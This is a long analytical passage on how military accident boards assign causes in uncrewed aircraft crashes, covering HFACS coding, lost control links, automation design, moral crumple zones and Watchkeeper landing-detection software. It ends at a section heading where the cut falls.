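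The poor coordination began about 15 minutes before takeoff. A mission support officer tried to go through the takeoff data, and the pilot interrupted with "we'll get it on the roll". The crew had also been unsure which data to load, because two callsigns were similar. Switching to manual control at low altitude broke no rule. The squadron's crews were used to doing it because they had to turn soon after takeoff at Cannon Air Force Base, their home base in New Mexico. Whether the habit belongs under supervision or only under organisation depends on what the squadron's leaders knew about it, so an investigator could reasonably fill in the third row differently.

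In this case, factors rank lower the further they are from the pilot's actions. HFACS pushes investigators to give more weight to the conditions behind those actions. Under version 8.0 they must attach at least one precondition to every unsafe act, so "the pilot forgot" cannot stand as a complete explanation. Version 7.0 treats a factor as causal if correcting it would probably have prevented or reduced the harm, and adds that "Cause does not imply blame." It also counts an event as only contributory if it is the highly probable result of another event, so a control that makes a particular error very likely should rank above the error. Accident board presidents do not have to rank factors this way.

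### When a machine's behaviour is a human factor

Version 8.0 has a code for an automated system that created a hazard. Investigators use it when the automation's design, reliability or logic impaired someone's performance. The code is one of the preconditions, in a group called "technological environment" that also covers seats, switches and obstructed views. Investigators therefore record an autopilot that misled a pilot as part of the circumstances in which the pilot acted.

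A report can list human factors even when nobody made an error. The August 2025 board blamed a chafed wire and did not fault the crew, yet it listed an automated system that created a hazard as a relevant human factor. Anyone who tallied human factors across reports without reading them would count that loss as partly human-caused.

The Department of Defense has a safeguard against using the code to excuse designers. Investigators who use any code in the technological group must also decide which organisational failures of resources or policy apply, and must report the hazard to the agency that buys or supports the equipment. The designer may therefore hear about the problem even though it is recorded as a human factor in the statistics.

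Other classifications separate human error from automation failure differently. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises a scheme by Skraaning and colleagues that counts "human-automation interaction breakdowns" as a type of automation failure. These breakdowns occur when the design takes too little account of what people can do, so that the system does not behave as the operator expects. Investigators could agree on the facts and still classify the Reaper pilot's misreading of the programmed climb as a human factor under HFACS and as an automation failure under Skraaning's scheme.

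Williams found that HFACS coding of Army accidents had shown the importance of decision-making and crew skills but had revealed no specific design shortcomings, and so re-examined 74 accident records. Analysing the codes together can still point to design problems, however. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, coded 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, 48 of which involved the crew. They looked for latent failures that tended to occur with particular kinds of error, and concluded that organisational factors and the technological environment lay behind most of the mishaps. Their result depends on which preconditions investigators had noticed and recorded.

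### The Reaper with no route home

On 3 September 2023 an Ohio Air National Guard crew was flying a Reaper back to its launch base in Africa when part of the electrical system failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* gives the board's account. The pilot correctly diagnosed a failed starter-generator. An alternator could power the essential flight electronics all the way back, but the satellite link would last only as long as the batteries. Before the link failed, the crew needed to set the emergency mission, the Air Force's name for the lost-link profile, so that the aircraft would return to the launch crew by itself.

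The Reaper's pilot made many checklist errors and calculated the remaining flying time as if both generators had failed. The operations supervisor told the pilot to try a generator reset, a step meant only for an aircraft judged unrecoverable, and the crew became unsure what had gone wrong. They decided to crash-land at a forward base. The supervisor then told the pilot to climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and made the base harder to reach. The crew decided instead to ditch near an American ship and set the Reaper circling there. When the batteries ran out, the aircraft had no emergency mission to follow and kept circling for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel.

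The pilot's errors explain the loss most directly. Following the checklist would have confirmed the diagnosis and led the crew to set the emergency mission. Investigators found that setting it at any time before the batteries gave out would have saved the aircraft. The crew that faced a similar failure in December 2014 had uploaded a route before turning off their satellite link.

The supervisor's conduct helps explain why nobody corrected the pilot. The supervisor was an evaluator pilot, qualified to assess other pilots, but did not follow the checklist correctly either. The supervisor was also the only person speaking to the launch crew and the air operations centres, so people who might have recognised that the aircraft could get home heard a confused account of what was wrong with it. HFACS version 8.0 has a code for a supervisor who uses too much or too little authority, and tells investigators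 to treat a supervisor who commits an active failure as a second "mishap person". This supervisor seems to fit both descriptions.

The pilot's inexperience made such errors likely. Investigators described the pilot's knowledge of the electrical system as poor. In a training simulation, the pilot had been slow to recognise emergencies, had missed checklist steps and had often been incoherent, and had to repeat the training. Part of the explanation therefore lies with supervision and the organisation. When investigators record a lack of proficiency, version 8.0 requires them to consider supervisory or organisational codes too, such as whether a leader gave the task to someone who was not ready for it. The reported findings put most of the blame on the pilot and the supervisor, although neither of them alone decided that the pilot was fit for the mission.

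None of these findings concerns the console, but a prominent warning that the link was about to fail and no route home was set might have alerted the operator to the omission, whoever made it.

### Errors that the controls invited

Some older drones had controls that made certain errors easy to make. Williams often had only a sentence or two about each accident, too little to judge any one crew fairly, but several descriptions are clear about what the equipment did.

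The Shadow is a small Army reconnaissance drone that crews control using computer menus. During one mission, a Shadow was damaged when its automatic landing system failed, and the crew sent it a command to kill its engine. The damaged antenna never received the command, so the ground control station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. The same station then took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land and sent it the pending command, which stopped its engine and caused it to crash.

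Williams classified this accident as both a procedural error and a display design problem. The crew had not completed the checklist before the transfer, and the display did not clearly show that the command was still pending. Correcting either problem would probably have saved the second aircraft, so a but-for test does not distinguish between them. But the checklist remedy works only if the crew completes it, whereas software that tied the command to the first aircraft would have prevented any crew from accidentally sending it to the second.

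Handovers have caused similar trouble with other drones. In a Coast Guard trial of the Altair, the receiving station apparently had a fuel switch out of position, and the engine stopped when that station took control. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. During a Predator handover, the crew performed checklist steps out of order, which turned off the engine and the system that keeps the aircraft stable. The aircraft dived into the ground.

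In another Predator mishap, the pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. Williams counted this as a procedural error but found it notable that the system allowed it. Anthony Tvaryanas, the Air Force researcher who later wrote the 2008 study with Thompson, had already listed unprotected critical commands among the Predator's display problems. The pilot did start the program, so "operator error" is accurate, but it explains very little because a command that nobody should use in flight was available and easy enough to trigger by accident.

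The sequence of function keys that controlled the Predator's lights was almost the same as the sequence that cut off the engine, so an operator adjusting the lights could have shut off the engine by mistake. Williams does not connect this to any crash. A British panel that found this problem while investigating something else could have recorded it as an "other" factor.

The Predator's autopilot made it difficult for a pilot to take over quickly. The stick had no effect while the autopilot was engaged, and disengaging it meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. The main forward display did not show whether the autopilot was on. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, a Predator covers about 250 metres in seven seconds. A board that finds a pilot "delayed" in taking manual control should subtract those seconds from the delay before judging the pilot.

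Safety specialists sometimes ask whether another trained person in the same position would probably have made the same error. Two older drones, the Hunter and the Pioneer, come close to a natural experiment on this question. A pilot standing beside the runway landed them by sight with a hand-held controller, and left and right were reversed from the pilot's viewpoint when the aircraft flew towards them. Landing errors by these pilots accounted for 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents and 46 of the Pioneer's 68. So many similar errors are unlikely to come from a few poor pilots. The Shadow landed automatically, so it had no runway pilot and no errors of this kind, but its landing system failed in 6 of its 24 accidents.

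The test is less conclusive for a Reaper that crashed in Nevada on 5 December 2012. Someone had converted the pilot's workstation from Predator to Reaper operations without setting up the throttle properly. According to the U.S. Air Force report, once the pilot turned off the autopilot's altitude hold, the misconfigured throttle commanded reverse thrust whenever it was not fully forward. The pilot did not recognise this, headed home early because of what seemed to be an engine problem, and let the aircraft slow until it stalled. The throttle would have confused many pilots, but fewer would have let the speed fall so far, since watching airspeed is basic to flying. The board president listed the throttle settings first among the causes.

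### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people may wrongly assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator bears the moral and legal responsibility for the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

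An example fits the claim only if the operator had little control and received blame out of proportion to that control. Elish does not deny that operators make errors. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They did so because a valve had jammed open and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Early headlines blamed human error.

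Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose into a stall instead of lowering it. French investigators described a combination of factors, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human a specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so the failure is attributed to the pilot.

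Research on road vehicles supports part of this account. Experiments cited in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that people may blame humans for crashes even when automation shares control or limits their ability to intervene. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. But accident boards might be less prone to this bias, because they have training and data that the public lacks.

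Elish also acknowledges that operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the accidents were investigated for months before they were publicized. Military boards also investigate for months before they publish, so by Elish's reasoning, operators should be less likely to become crumple zones.

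### Crews that boards blamed and crews they cleared

Several boards have not blamed the crew when equipment failed and left it with little control, which suggests that boards do not generally blame the nearest human. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Confused Predator* describes an aircraft that lost coolant, which left a temperature sensor exposed to the outside air. The engine's computer misread this as a cold start, overrode the pilot's commands and enriched the fuel until the crew had to bring the aircraft down in the sea. The investigation found that the operator had troubleshot the problem properly. After a Reaper fell into Lake Ontario in November 2013, the board blamed failed navigation systems and invalid data reaching the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* reports that the crew had started the appropriate emergency checklist. The April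 2019 board cleared a crew whose own action had made things worse. In the December 2024 loss, Task & Purpose reports, investigators found no contributing errors or negligence by the crew, the maintainers or the leadership.

Other boards blamed crews even though equipment had failed first. A Reaper's control system began malfunctioning shortly after takeoff in Romania in July 2022. According to Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023), investigators blamed the launch crew's "channelized attention" and poor "basic airmanship". Channelized attention means concentrating on a few cues and missing the rest. HFACS classes it as a precondition, so investigators should go on to ask what was holding the crew's attention. In the November 2015 crash, the board president found that the alternate crew's poorly calibrated station was the cause, and the U.S. Air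 Force report listed the generator failure only as a contributing factor. At Victorville, California, in January 2023, the board found that pilot error had led to the loss of the link.

The two groups differ mainly in whether the crew still had a reasonable chance to save the aircraft. A pilot cannot repair a decoupled propeller or override an engine computer that does not respond to commands. The crew in September 2023 had an aircraft that could fly home, a correct diagnosis, a checklist that covered the problem and time to use it. Their control was not limited in the sense Elish requires, and the errors were theirs and the supervisor's. The board also blamed someone besides the person at the controls, which would not be expected if blame simply fell on the nearest human. These selected cases cannot show how often boards assign blame correctly, but they are evidence against the idea that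 boards blame the operator by reflex.

Headlines fit Elish's account better. A Global Hawk crashed in North Dakota in August 2021 after a workstation locked up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's headline, *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*, doesn't mention the workstation. The article reports that the pilot and instructor failed to notice that the aircraft was 4,000 feet too high on its final approach. The board also named the lockup as a cause, along with another pilot's failure to cut a control link promptly.

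Of these board findings, the one on the February 2024 crash comes closest to a crumple zone. The pilot skipped a clear checklist step, and a simulator test showed that raising the throttle within 18 seconds of taking manual control would probably have saved the aircraft. That is enough time for a trained pilot to find a lever at idle, so it was fair to fault the pilot. But the automatic system ran the engine at full power while the lever stood at idle, and it let the pilot take over despite the mismatch. It worked as designed, much like the certified autopilot in Elish's argument. The board president's two causes and two contributing factors cover the pilot's actions, the crew's coordination and the height at which the pilot switched to manual control, but not the design that let the pilot switch with the lever at idle.

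## Loss of the control link

In most of the crashes that boards have blamed on operators, the aircraft received its commands, and the dispute was over whether they were the right ones. In other mishaps, the aircraft stopped receiving commands or the crew stopped receiving video from the aircraft. Investigators can easily establish that a link dropped, because a warning appears on the crew's screens and the ground station logs the time. It is harder to establish whether losing the link caused the crash. Designers expect links to fail now and then, and they give the aircraft a lost-link profile so that it can survive without one. When an aircraft crashes soon after losing its link, something else has therefore usually gone wrong as well.

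### How links fail, and what the aircraft should do

A drone's link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries video and instrument readings back. If only the uplink fails, the crew can still watch the aircraft but can't steer it. If only the downlink fails, the crew may still be steering the aircraft but can't see where it is going.

Control link equipment can fail on the ground or on the aircraft. For takeoffs and landings, a cable connects the Reaper's control station to a ground data terminal, the antenna unit that exchanges signals with the aircraft by line of sight. According to the U.S. Air Force report on the August 2023 crash at Kanoya, maintainers found on 6 July that this fibre-optic cable had snapped. On 12 August, they replaced an antenna on the aircraft because the signal was weak. On 21 August, the day before the crash, someone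 reported that the antenna was turning too slowly to stay pointed at the ground terminal. The equipment passed an operational check after each of these problems.

A slow antenna can break the link, partly because the antennas at the two ends have to face each other. The aircraft's own body can also block the path between them. The link also fails when its power runs out, as it did in September 2023 on the Reaper that had no route home. Other transmitters can drown out the signal, which is called interference when it is accidental and jamming when it is deliberate.

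An aircraft can detect the loss of its uplink, because commands stop arriving, but not the loss of its downlink, because it can't tell whether anyone on the ground is receiving. The Reaper's lost-link logic therefore starts when the uplink has been missing for a set time, and the flight computer takes over. If the aircraft is low, it climbs to a preset height on a preset heading, usually the runway's, and then flies the emergency mission the pilot has entered. During a fast takeoff or landing run, a version called high-speed lost-link logic sets full power and gets the aircraft into the air, away from people and buildings.

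If the uplink returns, the logic resets. If the pilot was flying manually when the uplink failed, the aircraft then immediately adopts the current settings of the pilot's controls.

### Lost links that were symptoms

*Electrical failure caused Predator's 2017 crash in Turkey* (Air Force Times, 2019) describes the first of two crashes, four days apart, of Predators flying from Incirlik. On 17 August 2017, a launch crew handed the aircraft to the mission crew with no sign of trouble. Twenty-seven seconds later it pitched down by itself and the mission crew lost their video. The launch crew still had a picture, and watched the aircraft roll and dive into the ground. The investigation board found that an electrical failure had jammed the left tail. If the launch crew had already switched off their receiver, the clearest sign of trouble might have been a lost link.

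On 21 August the second Predator was at 13,000 feet, about 90 minutes into its mission, when the crew lost contact. They were still working on the problem when radar controllers told them that the aircraft had crashed. The U.S. Air Force board found no evidence that it had tried to fly its emergency mission. General Atomics tested the primary control module, a critical part of the flight controls, from the recovered wreckage and found that it behaved inconsistently. The company's analysts concluded that a fault in the module's processor or circuit board had probably cut the link. The board president, Lieutenant Colonel Alfred Rosales, named the module's failure as the cause of the crash, although Air Force Times reported the cause as the loss of the satellite link.

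The failed module caused both the lost link and the crash. Once the module failed, the aircraft would probably have crashed even if the link had stayed up, so the lost link was a symptom. The aircraft also did not fly its emergency mission, which supports this conclusion because an aircraft that had lost only its link should have flown the programmed route.

General Atomics also thought that rough handling during shipping or storage had probably damaged the module, which would shift responsibility away from its maker. Rosales rejected this. Maintainers had installed the module only six days earlier, after the previous one malfunctioned in routine checks. The new module had passed its own checks and worked for 90 minutes, and the technician who installed it contradicted the company's account. These objections are reasonable but not decisive, since a module with an intermittent fault can pass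 a check and work for 90 minutes, and the technician and the company each had an interest in the answer. Rosales found no contributing factors, which left the origin of the damage unresolved.

The order of events can also show that a lost link was a symptom of an earlier failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Reaper that crashed into Lake Ontario in November 2013 lost its link while the crew was turning it around, after its navigation systems had failed.

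### Crashes that followed the link's return

Losing the link close to the ground can lead to an accident even when nothing else is wrong with the aircraft, because it has little room to fly its lost-link profile. In two such crashes, the link's return contributed more directly to the accident than its loss did.

A Predator began its takeoff run at an air base in the Middle East or Central Asia on 28 April 2015. All Predators start up on the same default frequency, and the pilot is supposed to switch to an assigned one. The U.S. Air Force board found that this pilot had not switched. Two nearby ground terminals were transmitting, one on the default frequency and the other only one megahertz away, although the flight manual called for a separation of at least five megahertz. The crew's own transmitter was also working at about 0.5 per cent of its proper power.

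A radio signal weakens with the square of distance. Other things being equal, a transmitter at 0.5 per cent power is received as strongly as a full-power one about 14 times farther away, since 1/√0.005 is about 14. That can be enough to control an aircraft at the short distances of an airfield, and the crew kept control all the way to the runway. They noticed the signal weaken during the taxi, but the layout of the parking area and the antenna regularly caused that. The low power and the rival terminal's signal might each have been harmless alone, but at full power and the same distance the rival signal would have been about 200 times as strong.

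About 20 seconds into the takeoff run, the uplink failed. The Predator had just passed 40 knots, the speed above which its lost-link logic continues the takeoff. The pilot had been adding right rudder to correct a drift to the left, and added more when the aircraft did not respond. The emergency checklist's only step was to switch off the ground terminal so that no stray command could reach the aircraft. The pilot called for this three times and told the sensor operator to "Get up". About eight seconds passed between the start of the lost-link logic and the switch-off. In that time the uplink briefly returned, and the aircraft received a command for idle throttle and a large rudder input. It swerved right, lost the uplink again and ran off the runway at full power.

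The sensor operator may have been slow because the task was unfamiliar. On a mission crew, the pilot cuts the link from a menu, but on a launch crew the sensor operator has to stand up and turn off a switch. This sensor operator had spent 97 per cent of about 930 flying hours on mission crews and was working a launch unsupervised for the first time. The board recorded this under HFACS as "negative habit transfer", a precondition in which someone reverts to a habit from another setting.

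The Reaper at Kanoya crashed in much the same way on 22 August 2023, but during a landing. The pilot landed the aircraft manually and pulled the throttle to idle, as the procedure required.

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The uplink fails and the aircraft's logic sets full power |
| 12 | The aircraft lifts off again |
| 18 | The uplink returns and the engine drops to idle, matching the pilot's lever |
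| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and pitches up steeply, deepening the stall |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

Launch crews brief two remedies for this situation before every departure and arrival. They can move the throttle to match the power set by the lost-link logic, or switch off the ground terminal so the autopilot keeps control. This crew had 15 seconds to do either before the uplink returned, and had encountered the link trouble every day of their deployment.

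The president of the U.S. Air Force investigation board named two causes: the loss of the uplink, and the crew's failure to carry out and verify the go-around. As the president pointed out, the crew would have landed normally if the uplink had not been lost, so the loss passes the but-for test. But the aircraft was already climbing at full power when the uplink returned, and it would probably have flown away safely if the uplink had stayed off. The crash required the uplink's loss, its return and a throttle left at idle, and the president's causes cover only the loss and the throttle.

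The two boards also ranked the link loss differently. The president in the 2015 case named no separate cause, only three substantially contributing factors: the wrong frequency and the weak transmitter, which explained why the link had failed, and the slow switch-off. At Kanoya, the president named the loss itself as a cause and ranked the reasons for it lower, describing them as a "poor environment for datalink integrity". The difference may reflect how firmly each board could explain the failure. In the 2015 case, the flight logs and a test of the transmitter both showed very low output. General Atomics tested eight parts from the Kanoya Reaper and found one bad antenna cable, which had forced the crew to use a less suitable antenna for landing. It also found a misaligned ground terminal and degraded fibre-optic connections, but could not determine how the uplink had come back.

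The Kanoya board president counted an overlooked warning as a contributing factor. The HFACS code applies when people perceive and understand a warning but give priority to something else. Yet the board also concluded from recordings that the crew did not know the lost-link logic had started, though they could see the aircraft going around. Both findings can be right only if the crew understood that the uplink had failed but not how the aircraft was responding. Better training in cutting the link would help a crew that had set the warning aside, but a crew that had misread the aircraft's behaviour would need a clearer display.

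### Cutting a healthy link

Two Reaper takeoffs show why the cause of a lost link matters. The first was on 13 June 2021, at a base in the Middle East or Central Asia. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, reported that the launch crew lost the downlink during the takeoff run. The pilot had been correcting a pull to the left. The software continued the takeoff, as it was designed to do when a Reaper is moving faster than 50 knots and detects no uplink. Without the pilot's correction, the aircraft ran off the left side of the runway, hit a sign and burned.

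AFSOC does not explain how losing the downlink led to losing the uplink. The same interference may have blocked both, or the crew may have switched off the ground terminal, as the Predator checklist had required in 2015. The board president traced the interference to another aircraft powered on near the ground terminal. The named cause was the crew's failure to coordinate that power-up with the takeoff.

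In the second crash, at Victorville, California, on 18 January 2023, the link was working until the pilot had it cut. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) gives the board's account. The contractor crew were testing procedures for a programme that gathers data from hypersonic flights. Before takeoff, a gauge showed an angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) of between 6.5 and 7 degrees, when it should have read minus 1. The pilot and the crew chief missed it. Warnings appeared as the Reaper reached its liftoff speed of 78 knots. The sensor operator, who had not called out that speed, called for an abort. As the aircraft left the ground, the pilot ordered the link cut by saying "Kill the GDT" (ground data terminal). The Reaper never rose above 18 feet. It came down hard and veered off the runway, and its landing gear collapsed.

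The board president named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause. When investigators left the link on in the simulator, the aircraft still stalled and hit the runway hard, but they could control it until it stopped. This indicates that cutting the link removed the means of limiting the damage after the hard landing but did not cause the landing itself. A British panel might have called the decision an aggravating factor if it defined the accident as the hard landing, or a causal factor if it defined the accident as the run off the runway.

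Air Combat Command announced this result twice, in *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* and *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash*. Both attribute the crash to pilot error that led the operator to lose connectivity. The date, airport and $16.1 million in damage match the magazine's account, so all three describe the same crash and the same finding. Someone sorting mishaps by keyword could still file the crash under lost links or pilot error, or count it twice.

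The findings on the two takeoffs differ because the crews' actions came at different points. In 2021, poor coordination on the ground disrupted a link the crew needed, and the president looked for the cause in what had led to the lost link. In 2023, nothing had disrupted the link, so the president had only the pilot's decision to explain.

Cutting a link is sometimes the right response. Boards faulted the Kanoya crew for not doing it, the 2015 sensor operator for doing it too slowly, and a Global Hawk pilot in August 2021 for not doing it promptly. In the first two cases the link had already failed and might have returned at a bad moment. At Victorville, the link was the pilot's only means of control. The pilot may have cut it because the emergency resembled one for which cutting the link was a well-practised remedy.

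### The drone that hit its own ship

A control system can also fail while people who have reason to expect the failure are watching. On 16 November 2013, a control team at Point Mugu, California, flew a BQM-74 target drone, about 13 feet long, straight at the cruiser USS Chancellorsville to test the ship's missile defences. The team ordered the drone to turn away, but it did not respond. The drone punched a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost about $30 million.

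The Navy's investigation report on the USS Chancellorsville drone strike is dated 28 March 2014 (USNI News, *Document Investigation USS Chancellorsville Drone Strike*, 2014). According to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, equipment malfunctions were the main cause. But the control system had failed or malfunctioned several times earlier that day, and the team ashore launched the drone anyway and did not tell the ship's crew. Nobody aboard raised a "rogue drone" alert, and the crew did not fire when the weapons system recommended it. Claims Journal (2014) adds that the control tower at Point Mugu was slow to react.

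Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that virtually everyone involved had thought a hit extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence" made them slower to recognise the problem and act on it. He took administrative action against the ship's captain and three others aboard, and questioned whether the control team could continue to serve the fleet's ships.

The earlier failures affect how the causes rank. If the control system had first failed during that run, the equipment would explain most of what happened. Because it had already failed that day, the decision to aim another drone at a ship with people aboard was a separate error, which somebody could have corrected before launch. Not telling the ship about the failures made the error worse, since the crew might have been readier to shoot had they known. A drone that flies straight ahead after a control failure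 may be harmless over empty sea, but this exercise had put a cruiser in the way, so safety depended on a turn command that the team had reason to distrust.

### Two Predators without an explanation

Boards have the most trouble finding a cause when an aircraft loses its link and leaves little wreckage. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) describes a Predator that crashed in Southwest Asia on 18 September 2012, shortly after its crew lost the satellite link. The crew ran the correct checklist without success. The board president ruled out the ground station, the crew, maintenance and the weather, and thought a catastrophic loss of power might have come first. With limited wreckage, the president could not establish a cause by clear and convincing evidence.

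On 4 September 2017 another Predator disappeared at 13,000 feet, about 16 hours into a combat support mission and less than a minute after a new crew had taken their seats. The U.S. Air Force board found no fault in the cockpit or its data logs. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched the last known position and the emergency route but could not definitively locate the aircraft, and nobody found the wreckage. The board president concluded, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the cause was the loss of the link, which the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons".

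Only the second of these two losses has a named cause. The Air Force lowered its standard of proof between them, but two other losses make it doubtful that this change explains the difference.

| Loss | Standard of proof | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, September 2012 | Clear and convincing | Limited wreckage | Cause undetermined |
| Reaper, November 2013 | Clear and convincing | Failures that appeared before the link dropped | Navigation failure and invalid data |
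| Predator, 21 August 2017 | Preponderance | Recovered control module and data logs | Control module failure |
| Predator, 4 September 2017 | Preponderance | Ground data logs only | Lost link, reason unknown |

Under each standard, one board could explain what had gone wrong with the aircraft and one could not. The last two rows are especially comparable because Rosales presided over both inquiries, on the same type of aircraft and in the same month of 2018. Rosales named a failed part in the inquiry where there was a part to test.

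Swapping the standards of proof would probably not have changed the outcome of either unexplained case. The 2012 president considered a power loss possible but did not call it more likely than not, so the cause might still have been undetermined under the lower standard. In the 2017 case, the loss of the link was beyond dispute, and a president could have established it under the stricter standard. The presidents differed in what they were willing to call a cause. In 2012 the president wanted to know why the aircraft fell, while Rosales gave the last event that the evidence could support and stated that the evidence could not establish the chain of events beyond it. Another board stopped at a similar point when it could not determine why a Predator in Afghanistan had lost contact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predator Dropped Comm Link*.

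The 2012 answer is better. A Predator that loses only its link should fly its emergency mission, and nobody found this one on that route. Something else probably went wrong, either with the aircraft or with the route its pilot had entered. A sudden, total loss of power would explain both the lost link and the disappearance, and so would a failed control module like the one that had brought down another Predator two weeks earlier. In either case, the lost link would be a symptom. "Lost link" describes the last thing the crew knew about the aircraft, and listing it as a cause wrongly suggests that the loss has been explained.

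### Telling jamming from malfunction

Hostile jamming is a possible cause whenever a drone loses its control link in a war zone. A jammer and a badly chosen frequency can affect a receiver in much the same way, so investigators need evidence from outside the link as well as inside it. A failing transmitter usually makes the wanted signal fade while the background noise stays level, whereas a jammer raises the noise. A jammer also tends to affect other users of the same frequencies at the same time, while a damaged cable affects one aircraft. Tests on recovered parts can reveal a fault, and records of who was transmitting can identify a friendly source of interference.

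The April 2015 inquiry had most of this evidence. Logs and a test showed that the transmitter was weak, and investigators knew which other terminals were on and what frequencies they were using. In the June 2021 case, the friendly source of interference was the other aircraft, which had powered up. Finding a broken part doesn't rule out jamming, however, because a weak signal is easier to overpower.

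The best evidence that an uplink was jammed is the noise measured at the aircraft's receiver, which reaches the ground only if the downlink still works. If both links fail together and nobody recovers the aircraft, that reading is lost. The board investigating the Predator that vanished on 4 September 2017 had no such reading. Rosales ruled out the weather, the cockpit and human factors, but did not discuss jamming. Jamming the satellite link would not by itself explain the loss, because the Predator should still have flown its emergency mission. An enemy would also have had to disrupt its navigation or damage the aircraft.

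Public mishap reports are a poor guide to how often jamming brings down drones. If investigators find that hostile jamming destroyed a drone, the loss arguably counts as enemy action instead of a mishap and may never lead to an accident report. The jammed drones left in the mishap record would then mostly be those whose investigators never recognised the jamming.

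## Software that works as designed and still fails

Some drones crash because their own software steers them into the ground, even though the link is working and the crew has given no wrong command. "Software fault" is a poor description of such a crash because it covers four kinds of failure, and different people would have to repair each one.

A coding error makes a program deviate from its specification, the document that sets out what the program should do with any given input. A wrong requirement is a defect in the specification itself, which the program then implements as written. Bad input data comes from a sensor, a planner or an operator and causes wrong output from software that may otherwise be sound. A hardware fault is in the computer that runs the program.

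Investigators can often distinguish coding errors and computer faults from bad data and flawed specifications by comparing records. If the logged behaviour departs from the specification, they look for a coding error or a broken computer. If the logged inputs differ from what the aircraft was really doing, the data was bad. If the program followed its specification and the aircraft still crashed, the specification is suspect. It can be suspect even when bad data started the failure, because designers know that sensors fail and can specify how the software should respond.

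A Global Hawk mishap comes closest to a coding error. The aircraft follows a plan that people prepare before the flight, and a fault in the planning software set a taxi speed of 155 knots, about 290 kilometres an hour. The aircraft accelerated as the plan required and ran off the pavement. The error was in the planning program, but it reached the flight computer as bad input data, which a rule rejecting absurd taxi speeds would have stopped.

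In 2000 a Fire Scout, a small uncrewed Navy helicopter, shut down its engine at 498 feet because a damaged antenna had given it a false height close to zero. Shutting down the engine is correct after a landing. In the Reaper that fell into Lake Ontario in November 2013, the navigation systems failed and the autopilot then received invalid attitude data (wrong figures for the aircraft's pitch or bank). An autopilot given a false bank angle will try to correct a bank that does not exist.

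The Predator that crashed on 21 August 2017 probably had a hardware fault in the processor or circuit board of its control module. Wrong requirements are harder to document because outsiders rarely see a specification. The fault logic that accepted a loose washer's signals as commands in April 2019 may be an example. The fullest public evidence of such errors comes from Watchkeeper, the British Army drone that crashed twice in just over a year while its computer registered it as already landed.

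### How a Watchkeeper registers a landing

Watchkeeper is 6.5 metres long and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Thales UK was the prime contractor, and the Israeli company Elbit Systems supplied the aircraft. Operators send commands, and a flight computer moves the control surfaces on the tail and wings, including during takeoff and landing. The crew cannot move them directly.

The aircraft has no wheel brakes. It stops when its hook catches a cable across the runway, and until then it steers with its nose wheel. When the computer registers a landing, it therefore moves the two surfaces of the aircraft's V-shaped tail to press the nose wheel onto the runway. If the computer registers a landing while the aircraft is still in the air, the same movement starts a dive.

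A Watchkeeper prototype had a switch in the landing gear to detect landings. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains that Thales removed it because similar switches had failed on the older Hermes 450 and because the Army wanted to use rough, unprepared strips, where damage was more likely. Software replaced the switch, inferring a landing from height, acceleration and rotation. The nose gear still had a switch, but it served only to stop the targeting laser and radar from operating on the ground, and the landing software did not use it. That switch could not simply have taken over landing detection, because the nose wheel touches down last.

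The software applied four tests in order. In the list, A is roughly the aircraft's extra vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared. It is zero in steady flight, positive when the aircraft's apparent weight is above normal and negative when it is below. The pitch rate, q, is in degrees per second and is negative when the nose is dropping.

1. The "ground touch window" opens when the laser altimeters, which measure height by bouncing light off the surface below, read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second.
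2. While the window is open, the computer registers a touch if A − q exceeds 7 for a tenth of a second.
3. If the aircraft then feels slightly lighter than normal, by about 8 per cent, the computer registers a bounce.
4. After a bounce, if A exceeds about 1 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers the aircraft as on the ground and looks for no further bounces.

The second test checks only the difference between A and q. A large difference is a reasonable sign of touchdown because, when the main wheels hit the runway, the aircraft's apparent weight increases, making A positive, and its nose drops, making q negative. But if the nose is dropping at 12 degrees per second, A − q exceeds 7 whenever A is above −5. An aircraft with only about half its normal apparent weight, as it might have in a dive, could therefore pass a test for hitting the ground.

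The designers relied on the first test to prevent that, because a false touch matters only if the window is open, and the window was supposed to open a metre above the runway. Both Watchkeepers crashed after the window opened too early.

### WK031, October 2014

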